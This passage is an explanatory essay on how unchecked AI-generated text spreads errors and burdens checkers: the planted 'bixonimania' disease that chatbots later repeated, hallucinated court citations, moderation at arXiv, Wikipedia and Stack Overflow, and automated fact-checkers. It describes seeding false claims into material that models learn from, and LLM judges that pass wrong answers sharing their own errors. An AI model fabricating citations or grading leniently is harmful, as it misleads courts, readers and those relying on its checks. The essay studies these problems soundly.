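Finally, a developer collects the travel sites, the insurance article and perhaps some saved chatbot answers as training text. A filter could remove the false claim only if it detected that the claim was false, and a fluent page about ambulances contains no obvious sign of the error.

Models learn a fact better if it appears often in the training text, as Einstein's birthday does. They can learn a false claim just as well once several sites have copied it. Web search can pick up a corrected page within days, but the correction doesn't change a model already trained on the old version.

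Zhao and colleagues warn that AI models could learn and repeat references that earlier models invented, because developers often train on the open-access papers that contain them. They didn't test whether this happens. It would be hard to prove for a single claim, since a chatbot with web search might have found the claim online, and one without it might have made the same mistake again without learning it from training data.

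### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a false claim and followed it through most of these steps. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she describes mentioning a made-up eyelid condition, bixonimania, in blog posts and preprints. The supposed lead author worked at a university that doesn't exist, and his name means roughly "the lying loser". One paper stated that it was entirely made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

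Several chatbots began to mention bixonimania, a fake disease described in blogs and preprints. When Osmanovic Thunström told them about pink eyelids, they suggested it only after she had ruled out allergies and other common conditions and mentioned blue light from screens. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the preprints in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the Cureus paper made the chatbots treat the disease as more credible, although she can't separate its effect from that of the blogs and preprints. She had expected a human somewhere to filter the material out.

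Cureus retracted the paper only after the journal Nature asked about it, according to aicentral. Reading the preprints for a few minutes would have revealed that the disease was fake. Smithsonian magazine concludes that the scientists who cited the preprints had not read them.

This was a deliberate test with an unusual word, so a search for "bixonimania" would at first have found only her own material. A search about a false claim involving ambulances would also find correct pages. On the other hand, unlike hers, most false claims don't include a statement that the author made them up.

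The bixonimania story, a warning about people who cite things without reading them, was apparently misreported as it spread. According to aicentral, a popular social media thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people. The thread probably misread an estimate of how many people use ChatGPT for health information, which *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* puts at more than 40 million.

### A simple threshold model

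Suppose each reader who believes a claim passes it to *r* others, and a share *c* of those people catch the error. Each believer then produces *r*(1 − *c*) new ones. The claim reaches more people in every round if

*r*(1 − *c*) > 1

and eventually dies out if the left side is below 1. To stop the growth, the share who catch it has to be at least 1 − 1/*r*. If each believer tells 1.5 people on average, that is one third.

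Below the threshold, *N* initial believers lead to a total of *N*/(1 − *r*(1 − *c*)) believers, including the original *N*. The table uses 100 initial believers and *r* = 1.5.

| Share who catch the error | New believers per believer | Total believers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | keeps growing |
| 33.3% | 1.0 | 100 more each round |
| 40% | 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 400 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 250 |

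Near the threshold, a modest improvement in checking makes a large difference. Raising the share who catch the error from 40 to 50 percent prevents 600 of the 1,000 people from believing it. But people may catch far fewer errors. Statistics learners in the study by Li and colleagues had about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error. If people caught false claims at that rate, the number of new believers would grow whenever each believer told more than about 1.18 people.

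The model uses an average *r*, which is a poor guide to how far any particular claim will spread. Most people who read about Japanese ambulances tell nobody, while one newspaper can reach a million people. The audiences of different pages also overlap, so growth slows as a claim runs out of new people to reach. Finally, the model treats *c* as fixed, but it may fall as people see the claim repeated, or rise sharply if somebody who catches the error publishes a correction.

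The most serious problem for explanatory text is that a false claim can spread without readers passing it on. A page can sit unread for two years until a chatbot finds it and repeats the claim to many people at once. In the model, these people are a new batch of initial believers. Below the threshold, the total number of believers is proportional to *N*, so a claim with no tendency to grow can still mislead many people if a popular source repeats it.

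Social media data fit the model better. In *The Spread of True and False News Online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) studied about 126,000 chains of sharing on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, using the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations to separate true stories from false ones. False stories were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted, and true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. False stories also spread through longer chains, which suggested that they might spread differently.

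*Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) reanalysed the data. When it compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people, the differences in the shape of the chains almost disappeared. False stories still reached more people, but this result suggests that they spread in much the same way as true ones and that people shared them somewhat more readily. In the model's terms, *r*(1 − *c*) was higher for false stories.

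Applying the 70 percent figure to explanations would be a mistake. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories were more novel than true ones and provoked more surprise and disgust, which may be why people shared them. Few people will share a sentence about ambulance fees out of surprise or disgust.

### Supply and demand

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. People already had access to far more misinformation than they read, and most exposure is concentrated in a small group who seek it out. Producing more of it doesn't attract more readers, because attention is limited and demand for falsehoods hasn't grown. Better-written falsehoods add little, since people could already write convincing ones and readers judge a claim largely by its source and by what they already believe. Simon and Altay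 (2025) took a similar view of recent elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, after AI didn't have the effects many people had predicted.

Fact-checkers provide some support for this. Press Gazette reported during the 2024 British general election that fact-checkers were seeing much less AI-generated material than newsrooms had feared. Full Fact's 2026 report still found that misleading use of genuine information was more common than fabrication, according to Gulf Today (2026).

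But AI content has become a much larger part of Full Fact's work. Full Fact suspected AI involvement in four of its fact checks in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025. Its report *What's the harm?* (2026) says that by October 2026, AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked. This doesn't mean that a quarter of all misinformation comes from AI, because fact-checkers choose what to check and may pick AI fakes for being new or alarming.

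Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, tried to assess the harm from 112 pieces of false AI content that people in Britain saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. Ninety-four created a substantively false or misleading impression, and the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. Of all 112, 46 had substantial potential to cause specific consequences, such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health, and 66 had little or none.

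Most of the items were probably harmless, as sceptics would expect, but 46 is a lot for a collection that was never meant to be complete. The study judged potential consequences, which is easier than showing that an item caused any. We can also learn little from it about explanations, because the collection mixed false statements from chatbots with AI-generated video, fabricated audio and manipulated images, and the overall figures don't separate them.

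The sceptics' argument about demand doesn't apply well to honest mistakes in explanations. A traveller who looks up ambulance fees wants the right answer, whereas someone who reads a conspiracy site may want the story to be true. Suppose 1,000 people a month look up these fees and each reads one page. If 5 percent of the pages they read are wrong, 50 people read a false answer. If generated pages raise that share to 20 percent, 200 people do, even though nobody spends more time reading.

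The rate of invented references in biomedical papers rose more than twelvefold in about two years. Hardly any scientist wants to cite a work that doesn't exist, so the most likely explanation is that such references became much easier to produce by accident.

The argument about attention is stronger. A thousand new pages about Japanese ambulances don't create a thousand times as many readers, and most of the 146,932 invented references will mislead few people because few will look at them. Counting false statements without considering how many people read each one therefore exaggerates the harm.

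More generated text could even reduce the number of people who read something false. If it replaced less accurate pages, the share in the example that is wrong would fall below 5 percent. Pages written by people contain mistakes too, and many travel blogs are surely less accurate than the Wikipedia entries that Nature's experts reviewed. The supply of explanations therefore matters, but whether adding more helps or harms depends on how accurate the new text is compared with what people would otherwise have read.

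## Who does the checking when generated text arrives in volume

If the sender of a generated text hasn't checked it, a recipient who has to act on it must either check it or accept the risk that it is wrong. A judge can't ignore a legal brief, and a moderator who ignores a submission leaves its author waiting. Other readers don't have to act on what they read, so a traveller who doubts a blog post about ambulances can close the page.

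Suppose an employee generates a report that takes three hours to check and sends it to a manager without reading it. The checking the employee skipped now takes the manager three hours, or longer if the subject is unfamiliar. The employee has little reason to consider the manager's time. When such a report took four hours to write by hand, the writing time limited how many the employee could send.

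*AI Debt* compares this with technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts in code that must be fixed later. People who generate text faster than they check it take on an obligation to repair it, with a principal, an interest rate, a debtor and often a different person who bears the burden. In the ambulance example, the principal would be the half hour of checking that the blogger skipped, and the interest would be the extra work of correcting each copy of the claim on other sites. The blogger is the debtor, but the travellers and the journalist bear the burden. The comparison is imperfect, because a lender agrees to a loan, and the recipients of unchecked text usually had no say.

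### When submissions outnumber checks

Suppose ten volunteers moderate a website for an hour a day each. A typical submission makes four claims that matter, and each claim takes three minutes to check, so a submission takes 12 minutes. The volunteers can check 50 submissions a day, which is enough when 40 arrive. Then people start sending another 40 a day that they generated with AI and didn't check. The senders might spend 40 minutes in total producing submissions that take the volunteers eight hours to check.

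If *a* submissions arrive each day and the volunteers can check *c*, the backlog after *d* days is

(*a* − *c*) × *d*

If 80 submissions arrive each day and volunteers check 50, 900 are waiting after 30 days. A new submission then has to wait 18 days, even if its author wrote and checked every word. The site would need six more volunteers to keep up.

The volunteers could spend less time on each submission. They have 7.5 minutes for each of the 80, enough to check two or three of its four claims. If one of the four is false and they choose which to check at random, they miss it 37.5 percent of the time.

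Rejecting submissions that look generated is faster. Looking at each of the 80 for one minute leaves time for 43 full checks, so the volunteers have to reject 37 at a glance. They might reject 32 of the generated submissions and five of the others. The people who wrote those five did nothing wrong, and some may have used a model only to correct their English. Surface signs are also getting less useful. Singh (2025), writing about the preprint server arXiv, observes that presentation no longer indicates what it used to.

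A daily limit on submissions per person works when a few people send many each. If four people each send ten generated texts a day, a limit of two per person cuts their total from 40 to eight. That leaves 48 submissions a day in all, which the volunteers can handle. The limit has no effect if the 40 texts come from 40 different people.

### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had this problem within days of ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and its moderators temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT. The moderators, quoted in ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, said people were posting thousands of answers without the expertise or willingness to check them, and that recognizing a bad answer often required a detailed reading by someone who knew the subject. They said this had "effectively swamped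 our volunteer-based quality curation infrastructure".

Under the ban, moderators could penalise someone for posting a ChatGPT answer even if the post would otherwise have been acceptable. They only had to work out whether ChatGPT had written the answer, not whether it was right. This saved time if they could recognise ChatGPT's writing, but the company that runs the site came to object to such judgements. According to *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, the company for a time barred moderators across its network from acting on a post just because it seemed AI-generated, even if a detection tool agreed. Moderators could still remove bad answers, but they once again had to read closely to identify them.

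Wikipedia's editors usually settle disputes by discussion, which can take much longer than generating an article. In August 2025 they adopted a rule that lets an administrator quickly delete AI-generated articles that no human has reviewed. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the reasoning that a flood of bogus content is a problem if editors can't delete it just as quickly. One sign of an unreviewed article is a sentence addressed to the model's user, which the user pasted in with the rest. An administrator can spot this in seconds without checking any facts.

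Wikipedia now largely prohibits editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article text. If other editors establish that someone has a history of doing so, Wikipedia's *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* allows them to revert that person's edits without reviewing them. Anyone who wants to restore the text may first have to check that the sources are reliable and support it, and rewrite it where necessary.

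Removing generated text without checking it first puts the burden of checking on whoever wants to keep it. If an editor has added 200 generated paragraphs, volunteers can protect readers by removing them all and restoring the few that somebody thinks are worth checking. Some accurate paragraphs will also be removed, and they may never be restored.

### arXiv

Researchers post papers on arXiv before peer review, and volunteers screen them. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that the server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took about eight years to double, then about two years to double again. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

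AI helps people finish good papers sooner, and arXiv lets authors use it in their research if they disclose it and the work meets its standards. But Gault (2026) reports that arXiv is also seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more studies split across several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, so other people's papers can wait days or weeks.

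Gault also reports that computer science submissions grew sixfold in two years. If they made up even a third of all submissions in 2024, that growth would have put them above the 2026 total for all subjects, which is impossible. Avasthi (2026) gives the sixfold figure for arXiv's AI category alone, which is much more plausible.

arXiv first tried narrower rules. Since October 31, 2025, it has accepted review articles and position papers in computer science only with proof that a journal or conference has accepted them after peer review. The Decoder notes that these were never officially accepted types of paper, and that moderators had let them in at their discretion. The rule passes the checking to peer reviewers, who are often unpaid too and who already miss most invented references. In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where an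 academic email address had been enough before. In May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI text.

On October 1, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Before AI, moderators only had to restrain the occasional person who submitted far more than anyone could normally write.

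The cap could save moderators a lot of time if most of the poor papers come from a small group of prolific authors, as Dietterich's statement suggests. It does nothing about people who each submit one or two generated papers a month. Co-authors can also get around it easily by taking turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out, because the cap applies to the person who submits a paper.

### Courts

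In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent American case of its kind, lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers filed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The judge attached one of the fake decisions to the ruling as an illustration. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main legal research services, Westlaw and Lexis, then imported the fake decision's full text, with links to other fake cases. Both services fixed this within days, and they now attach warnings to decisions that discuss invented citations. By June 2026, Lexis had attached warnings to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797.

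The French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. About 60 percent of the American cases involve people without a lawyer. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

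The database's total had been 712 in late December 2025 and 1,455 on May 17, 2026, so it grew by about five cases a day for most of the year. The problem may have stopped accelerating, or the steady rate may reflect how many cases Charlotin has time to add. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that he was already adding five or six a day and quoted him as saying it was "starting to feel a bit too much". The database also can't include fake citations that nobody noticed.

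Each case takes somebody's time. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a federal appeals court said that fake cases and misstatements had forced it to verify every citation individually. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that the court ordered the lawyers to pay more than $30,000 for their opponents' legal fees, double costs, and $15,000 each as punishment.

Most penalties are much smaller. Vaquill found a dollar amount for 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000, counting both fines and awards of legal fees. Oregon's state appeals court set penalties of $500 per invented citation and $1,000 per invented quotation, according to Shadow AI Watch. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes a federal court using that scale to fine a lawyer $15,500.

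Fee awards do more than fines to return the cost of checking to the sender, because the money goes to the people who did the checking. Collecting it can be difficult, though. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer who, according to the judge, gave opponents the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

Courts also increasingly expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. In one California case, the court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award fees to the other side, which had not reported them. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a dispute over custody of a dog in which one lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer didn't notice they were fake and cited them in a proposed order, which the trial court adopted. The appeals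 court agreed that relying on fake cases was an error, but held that the man who appealed had lost the right to challenge it because his own lawyer had submitted the order.

There is a practical argument for relying on opposing lawyers to catch fake cases. They should read the cited cases anyway, and if they find the fakes, the judge may not have to. But the other side then routinely pays for one lawyer's carelessness, and a client can lose an argument because neither side's lawyer checked.

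### curl's bug bounties

A bug bounty is a payment to outsiders who report security flaws in a program. Each report explains how someone could attack the program, and the program's maintainers have to check whether the attack would work. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received seven reports within 16 hours and had logged 20 since the start of the year, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*.

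Twenty reports can be too many for a small team that has to investigate each one, even though that is far fewer than arXiv's 40,000 papers. The curl project stopped paying bounties at the end of the month. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's conclusion that bounties give people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

Suppose a bug bounty pays $1,000 and a generated report has a 1 percent chance of being valid. If generating a report takes one minute, the sender earns $10 a minute on average. If each report takes the maintainers an hour to investigate, they spend an average of 99 hours on false alarms for every real flaw. Without the bounty, the sender has no financial reason to send reports.

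Ending bounties for everyone meant the maintainers didn't need to decide which reports came from AI. A ban on AI would have excluded useful reports. According to Tsai in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. But honest researchers no longer get paid either, and some may now look for flaws elsewhere.

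### Workslop

In offices, the recipient is usually a colleague. Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab use the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but doesn't help anyone get the task done. In their survey of 1,150 full-time American employees, reported in September 2025, 40 percent said they had received workslop in the previous month. According to Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, 40 percent of workslop passed between peers, 18 percent went from employees to their managers, and 16 percent came from managers or people above them.

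These figures are based on what recipients remember and believe. A recipient may blame AI for a report that a colleague wrote badly without help, or fail to recognise one that AI generated. People also received empty reports before ChatGPT, and a single survey can't show how much has changed. The survey is decent evidence that many employees think their colleagues send them unchecked AI text, but weak evidence of how much of it there is.

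Later surveys tried to measure the time spent checking and correcting AI output. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, estimated that correcting and rewriting poor output cancels out 37 percent of the time people save with AI. In a survey by the document software company Foxit, ordinary users said they saved 3 hours 36 minutes a week and spent 3 hours 50 minutes reviewing the results, a net loss of 14 minutes, while executives had a net gain of 16 minutes.

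A difference of 15 minutes in either direction means little, because people estimate poorly how much time AI saves them, as METR's first trial showed. The surveys also mix checking one's own AI output with checking other people's, so they don't show how much work senders pass on. Chen and Stratton found longer code reviews after firms adopted AI agents, which is better evidence of the work passed on.

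### Comparing the remedies

The best evidence on bans comes from Stack Overflow. *Unraveling the Impact* compares the site before and after its ban with a programming forum on Reddit, so that changes affecting both cancel out. It finds that after the ban, Stack Overflow's answers became longer and more complex relative to Reddit's and got more upvotes. People also posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer posters were first-time contributors. A comparison using Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT supported the findings.

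Fewer posts presumably meant less work for moderators, but post counts don't measure their time. Upvotes show that readers liked an answer, not that it was correct. ChatGPT came out only days before the ban, so some of the missing programmers may have been asking it instead. The comparison with Reddit corrects for this only if ChatGPT drew people away from both sites at the same rate.

A reminder may achieve part of the same effect with almost no work. Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, tested a banner telling people that the site doesn't allow AI-generated answers. The number of answers didn't change significantly, but fewer posts were flagged as AI-generated, though some users may have just disguised their use of AI better.

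Bans on AI-generated text are hardest on people who write in a second language, particularly if the bans cover rewriting, as Wikipedia's does. Suppose a Japanese nurse who knows exactly how the hospital charge works drafts a paragraph about it in imperfect English and has a model correct it. The nurse has probably broken the rule, although a fluent writer could misremember the charge and type the mistake by hand without breaking it.

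Disclosure would let the nurse use the model, but it does little to reduce the checking. Avasthi opens a post criticising arXiv's cap by disclosing that Claude organised it from a rant, and that Avasthi then argued with the draft and revised it. Readers still have to check the post's claims. People who haven't checked their text also have the least reason to admit how they produced it. arXiv already required disclosure while its submissions were doubling. If moderators examined disclosed papers more closely, honest authors would wait longer than those who kept quiet.

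Moderators can apply a cap without judging who used AI or how good their English is. Avasthi objects that a cap lets moderators' spare time determine how much science gets published, when a researcher with AI tools can now go from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so one misjudged submission uses up half a month's allowance. Even without a cap, though, moderators would have time to screen only so many papers, and the rest would wait in a queue. The cap mainly shifts the waiting to prolific authors, which should benefit people who submit one paper a year.

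Penalties apply only to AI users who fail to check the output. There is little sign so far that they have reduced the number of fake citations in court, since the number of American cases involving lawyers kept rising as fines grew. But lawyers probably also used AI more, and courts probably became more alert to it, so there might have been even more cases without the fines.

A fixed fine also deters less as models improve. Suppose looking up a citation costs a lawyer $15 in time, and courts notice half of all invented ones. If 10 percent of citations are invented, Oregon's $500 fine makes each skipped lookup cost $25 on average, more than the lookup itself. If 1 percent are invented, a skipped lookup costs only $2.50. A lawyer who considered only the fine would then stop checking, although each fake would take just as much work to expose. Large fee awards and damage to a lawyer's reputation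 also discourage skipping.

Imposing a penalty takes work too. The technology reporter Anthony Ha writes that arXiv's one-year ban applies after a single offence, but a moderator must first flag the paper and a section chair must confirm the evidence, and the author can appeal. In Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026), a researcher doubts that arXiv's staff can do this at scale. A post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day raises the concern that an honest author might let one error slip through, and quotes arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, who says the aim is largely to stop people from repeatedly submitting terrible papers.

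Under a certification rule, senders must confirm that they have done the checking. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filers to certify that the legal authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. It is too early to know whether this helps. American lawyers were already responsible for what they signed, and hundreds of them still filed invented citations, so another signature may add little. Certification might help more with people who represent themselves and don't know that chatbots invent cases. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a general certification rule for AI and decided against it. The Ninth Circuit required certification only from one firm that it had sanctioned, for two years.

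A rule that applies to everyone can still burden some people more than others. arXiv now requires an English version of every paper, and accepts automated translation if it is faithful to the original. Idrissi calls the requirement a soft ban on scientific publishing in other languages, and objects to relying on automated translation in mathematics, where precision matters. Authors with weak English need the translation most, but they also have to judge whether it is faithful.

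## Ways to make checking cheaper

Caps and fines affect how much text arrives and who checks it, but not how long each claim takes to check. Software can do part of the checking, and writers can make the rest quicker. When nobody has time to check a whole text, checking a random sample of its claims can show roughly how many errors it contains.

### Automated fact-checkers

An automated fact-checker is software, usually built on a language model, that splits a text into claims, searches for evidence and gives a verdict on each claim. One of the best-known early examples is SAFE, which Wei and colleagues at Google introduced in 2024. Given the answer about Japanese ambulances, it would work roughly like this:

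1. A language model splits the answer into short claims, such as "There is normally a fee for it".
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone, here by replacing "it" with "calling an ambulance in Japan".
3. It drops claims that have nothing to do with the question.
4. It searches Google several times for each remaining claim, and can base a new query on earlier results.
5. It decides whether the search results support the claim.

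Wei and colleagues put the cost of automated checking at about $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for human raters. *MUCH* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models labelled its claims for about $50, a job that would have taken people about 100 hours.

SAFE did some unnecessary work. Song and colleagues found that it extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and split one statement about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, which leads to repeated searches. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 107 searches per answer for SAFE and about three for its own program. That program groups claims about the same subject, searches only when the model has low confidence about a group, and reuses its notes from earlier searches.

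Even the better programs let many errors through. On a collection of claims labelled by people, SAFE accepted 66 percent of the unsupported claims and EAVer accepted 36 percent, the lowest share in the comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42 percent without searching the web, while SAFE used about a hundred searches. EAVer runs on a small model, so a similar program built on one of the best models of late 2026 might do better.

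Checking a claim is easier when the checker is given the source. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their company's program on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of 29,320 claims, each paired with a document that may or may not support it. The benchmark measures balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so random guessing scores 50 percent. By mid-November 2026, the best published system averaged 79.5 percent. The company's program scored almost exactly the same, with about 60 percent on the hardest of the 11 datasets and 91 percent on the easiest.

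The program combines three language models. When used alone, two of them each accepted about 89 percent of supported claims and caught about 67 percent of unsupported ones. The table applies those rates to a 300-claim report, assuming that a person spends three minutes on each claim the software flags.

| | 1% of claims false | 10% of claims false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 3 | 30 |
| False claims the software flags | 2 | 20 |
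| True claims the software flags | 33 | 30 |
| Time to check the flagged claims | 1 hour 45 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| False claims left in the report | 1 | 10 |

A full check by hand would take 15 hours. The software saves most of that work but leaves a third of the errors in place, which may be a good tradeoff for a blog post but is a poor one for a court filing. These rates also assume that the software already has the right document.

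Some verdicts are much more reliable than others. When the same two models were both highly confident that the document supported a claim, they were right 98.7 percent of the time. This happened for only a fifth of the claims, so the rest still needed closer checking.

Long research reports are even harder to check. Huang and colleagues found in *DeepFact* that SAFE judged only 56 percent of specialist claims correctly. It rejected most of the true ones, because search snippets rarely contain the evidence for a technical claim. Their own agent did much better but cost $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims together reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell from 83 to 76 percent. For 300 claims, that would save about $285 and add about 20 wrong verdicts.

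### Recognising a fact and recalling it

A language model can be useful for checking text that it or a similar model wrote, because it can recognise a fact that it failed to recall, much as a person may forget a name and then spot it in a list. Recognising an answer is easier because the model only has to choose between yes and no, rather than assemble the answer piece by piece from everything it could write next.

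In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist, so that no model could have seen them before. The models read ten differently worded sentences about each fact, and the researchers regularly tested whether they could state it and whether they could tell a right version from a wrong one. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. When training moved on to unrelated material, they soon lost the ability to state the facts but kept much of the ability to recognise them.

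Commercial models show the same gap on real facts that get moderate coverage. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown scores to check, it accepted 80 percent of the right ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones. If two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and the model judges each version separately, it will accept only the right score 70 percent of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one about 2 percent of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither.

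A second look by the same model can therefore catch some errors, though perhaps fewer than these figures suggest. The wrong scores in the test were altered versions of the right ones, and a model may find its own mistakes more believable. Models could also both state and recognise well-covered facts, such as recent stock market prices, and did badly at both for many old lottery numbers, so a second look would probably help less in those cases.

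Recognition can fail when a fact changes. After Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer when asked, but still accepted the old one as correct. The new training text had not included a statement that the old answer was now wrong. Real updates often omit this too. An article about the ¥7,700 charge in Matsusaka may never mention the older guides that correctly stated there was no charge, and a model trained on both may accept either claim. A checker without web search is therefore a weak defence against outdated claims, which readers also find hard to catch.

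Davidson and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. Both were worse at rejecting a false claim about a song's position in the American charts if the song had held that position a week earlier or later. Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer didn't help overall, because it became more likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

### Shared errors and bad evidence

A checker has a good chance of catching a writer's mistakes if the two make mistakes independently. But language models learn from much the same text, so their mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong options would produce a match 33 percent of the time.

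The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Those models were from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones show a similar pattern. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right on more than 90 percent of the stock prices, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as expected by chance. A different type of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built only to make decisions and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

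Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in maths, logic and general knowledge and then judge one another's solutions. The judges accepted wrong solutions more often when a stronger model had written them. In some cases a strong judge did little better than a weak one.

The judges in that study had no sources to consult. Outside evidence can correct an error that both models share, if it is the right evidence. When *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* replaced the evidence that several programs had found with evidence that human annotators had chosen, the programs' accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. Bad evidence can be worse than none. Two versions of Meta's Llama model became less accurate on climate claims from social media when they were also given search results.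 Both are fairly old, and a newer model might be better at ignoring irrelevant pages.

Ignoring irrelevant pages won't help when a page is relevant but wrong. A checker that searches in English might treat the three travel sites with the false ambulance fee as confirming one another. Restricting the search to approved sites, as Niwa and colleagues did, would avoid this mistake, but it would also exclude correct pages on unapproved sites.

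### How people use a verdict

A correct verdict helps only if people respond to it sensibly. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people political headlines with a language model's assessment of each. The model correctly identified 90 percent of the false headlines, but its assessments did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by people did improve it.

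The harm came when the model wrongly called a true headline false, which made people believe it less, and when the model was unsure about a false headline, which made people believe it more. The one benefit was that people became more willing to share true headlines that the model had labelled correctly. Among participants who could choose whether to see the assessments, those who chose to see them were more likely to share both true and false headlines. They were also more likely to believe false headlines, but not true ones. This last result is harder to interpret because people who ask for a fact-check may differ from those who don't.

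A newer model would presumably mislabel fewer headlines. Uncertain verdicts are harder to eliminate, because even three professional annotators with many web pages to consult left 29 percent of the statements in the Japanese collection undecided. Readers who take "undecided" to mean "probably fine" are worse off than if they had seen no verdict.

The specialists in *DeepFact* made much better use of an AI agent's verdicts. On the hidden claims with known answers, the specialists alone were right 61 percent of the time and the first agent 73 percent. After reading the agent's verdicts and reasons, the specialists were right 80 percent of the time. When the agent was wrong, specialists who had been right kept their verdict in more than four cases out of five, but those who had also been wrong never found the right answer.

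The people in Huang and colleagues' study knew the subject, had been told to accept a change only if the agent's case was stronger than the existing one, and knew that some of the claims were tests. Someone scrolling past headlines has none of these advantages. An automated checker is probably most useful to a person who would have checked the text anyway and who can see the evidence as well as the verdict.

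### Text built to be checked

Checkers spend much of their time searching for evidence that a careful writer has often already found. For the Japanese collection, searches turned up 10,011 different pages, of which the annotators used 667. A writer who records the right page and copies out the passage that settles the claim saves later readers from repeating that search.

For example, a guide could print the claim that ambulances in Japan are free next to the sentence that the annotators relied on, which states that ambulance users "currently bear no charge". Irons and colleagues found that readers with source passages accepted far fewer wrong answers than readers with a model's explanation. The automated checkers that Niwa and colleagues tested also did better when they received the deciding passage than when they had to find it.

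Suppose a writer spends one minute per claim copying out a passage, or an hour for a text of 60 claims. A reader might then need 12 seconds per claim, about the speed of Chiang and Lee's freelancers when they checked biographies against Wikipedia. Checking the whole text would take 12 minutes instead of three hours, so the first reader who checked everything would save more time than the writer spent. Facts in a biography are easier to check than most, so the real saving would often be smaller.

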